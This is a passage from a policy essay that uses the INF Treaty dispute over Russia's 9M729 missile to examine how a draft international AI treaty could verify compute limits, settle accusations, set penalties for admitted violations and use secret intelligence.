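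### A test that both sides accept beforehand

The INF Treaty had no agreed procedure for measuring a missile's range. START I, signed four years later, required each side to give the other nearly all the telemetry from its missile tests (the signals a missile sends back in flight), along with the equipment and information needed to read it. Under a similar rule for cruise missiles, telemetry might have shown whether the 9M729's engine stopped because it had run out of fuel.

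Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to specify in advance who picks the intervals of the computation to repeat, which chips to use, how close a match must be and what counts as a failure. Computers round numbers, so doing the same calculations in a different order can produce a slightly different result. Baker and colleagues found six obstacles to exactly repeating the work of a finished model, and a fairly simple remedy for each.

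The draft treaty leaves much of this to annexes that nobody has written and lets the technical body choose the methods later, subject to an American or Chinese veto. An accused government could therefore reject the test in the middle of a dispute, the situation the two sides faced in Geneva.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) doubts that such a test is possible. Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. This is a serious objection to a treaty that bans "dangerous" models. It has less force against one that limits the number of operations, because inspectors can count them. Disputes over that limit would be easier to settle, but the count reveals less about what a model can do.

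### Who decides

The INF Treaty's commission could only discuss a charge. The draft AI treaty is faster and gives its Executive Council more power. An accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days, after which the Council can find a violation and order more monitoring, the surrender of hardware or sanctions. But the Council acts by consensus. If that rule covers findings of a violation, as it appears to, a charge by Washington against Beijing, or the reverse, would go unresolved, as the 9M729 charge did.

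The draft allows any party with credible evidence to take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks and military strikes, and asks the others not to retaliate. A deadlocked Council could therefore leave the accuser to choose between doing nothing and using force.

Negotiators could instead separate the facts from the penalty. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors report what they find, and governments decide what to do about it. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods as a possible guide for AI. In an AI agreement, technical staff could publish whether a repeated run had matched, and no party would have the right to stop them. A similar independent finding would probably not have made Russia give up the 9M729, but it could have given the NATO allies firmer evidence than American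 briefings well before they endorsed the charge in December 2018. Great powers may refuse even this, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists the institution's powers and decision-making process among the open questions.

### What an admission costs

Russia risked losing its ordinary Iskander launchers if it admitted the violation. An AI rule that prohibited every model descended from a banned one would give a company a similar reason to deny a violation if it had built all its products on that model.

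Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps for unclear cases: a request for clarification, a closer investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown and partial penalties. Negotiators could extend this to proven violations, with lighter penalties for those that are admitted. A company that admitted an oversized training run might have to subtract the excess from its future allowance and accept resident inspectors for some years, while one that concealed it would lose its chips. A lighter penalty for admitting a violation would have given Russia a reason to talk in 2013, when it had probably not yet deployed any 9M729s. But a developer might break the limit and accept the lighter penalty, especially if the model it kept was valuable. The penalty for an admitted violation would therefore have to outweigh the model's value, which is hard to estimate.

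### Using secret evidence

The United States weakened its case by keeping its tracking data secret. Scher and colleagues want governments to give intelligence to a special division of the technical body in their draft AI treaty, which would keep it confidential. But the draft also says that the body "does not filter or withhold information" from the United States and China, so American intelligence about a secret Chinese data centre would go to China. They mention a remedy used in intelligence sharing, which is to forbid anyone from passing on information without the consent of the agency that supplied it, but the treaty text would have to include this rule.

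A safer approach is to use secret information only to decide where to look. The accuser would give inspectors a place and a date, and the inspectors would gather new evidence they could publish. The IAEA did this in the early 1990s, when it used intelligence from member states to demand a special inspection in North Korea, which it suspected of producing undeclared plutonium.

North Korea refused. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could also prepare for this by defining a refusal to cooperate as itself a violation. The accuser would then not have to reveal how it knew about the site, because anyone could see that the inspectors had not got in.
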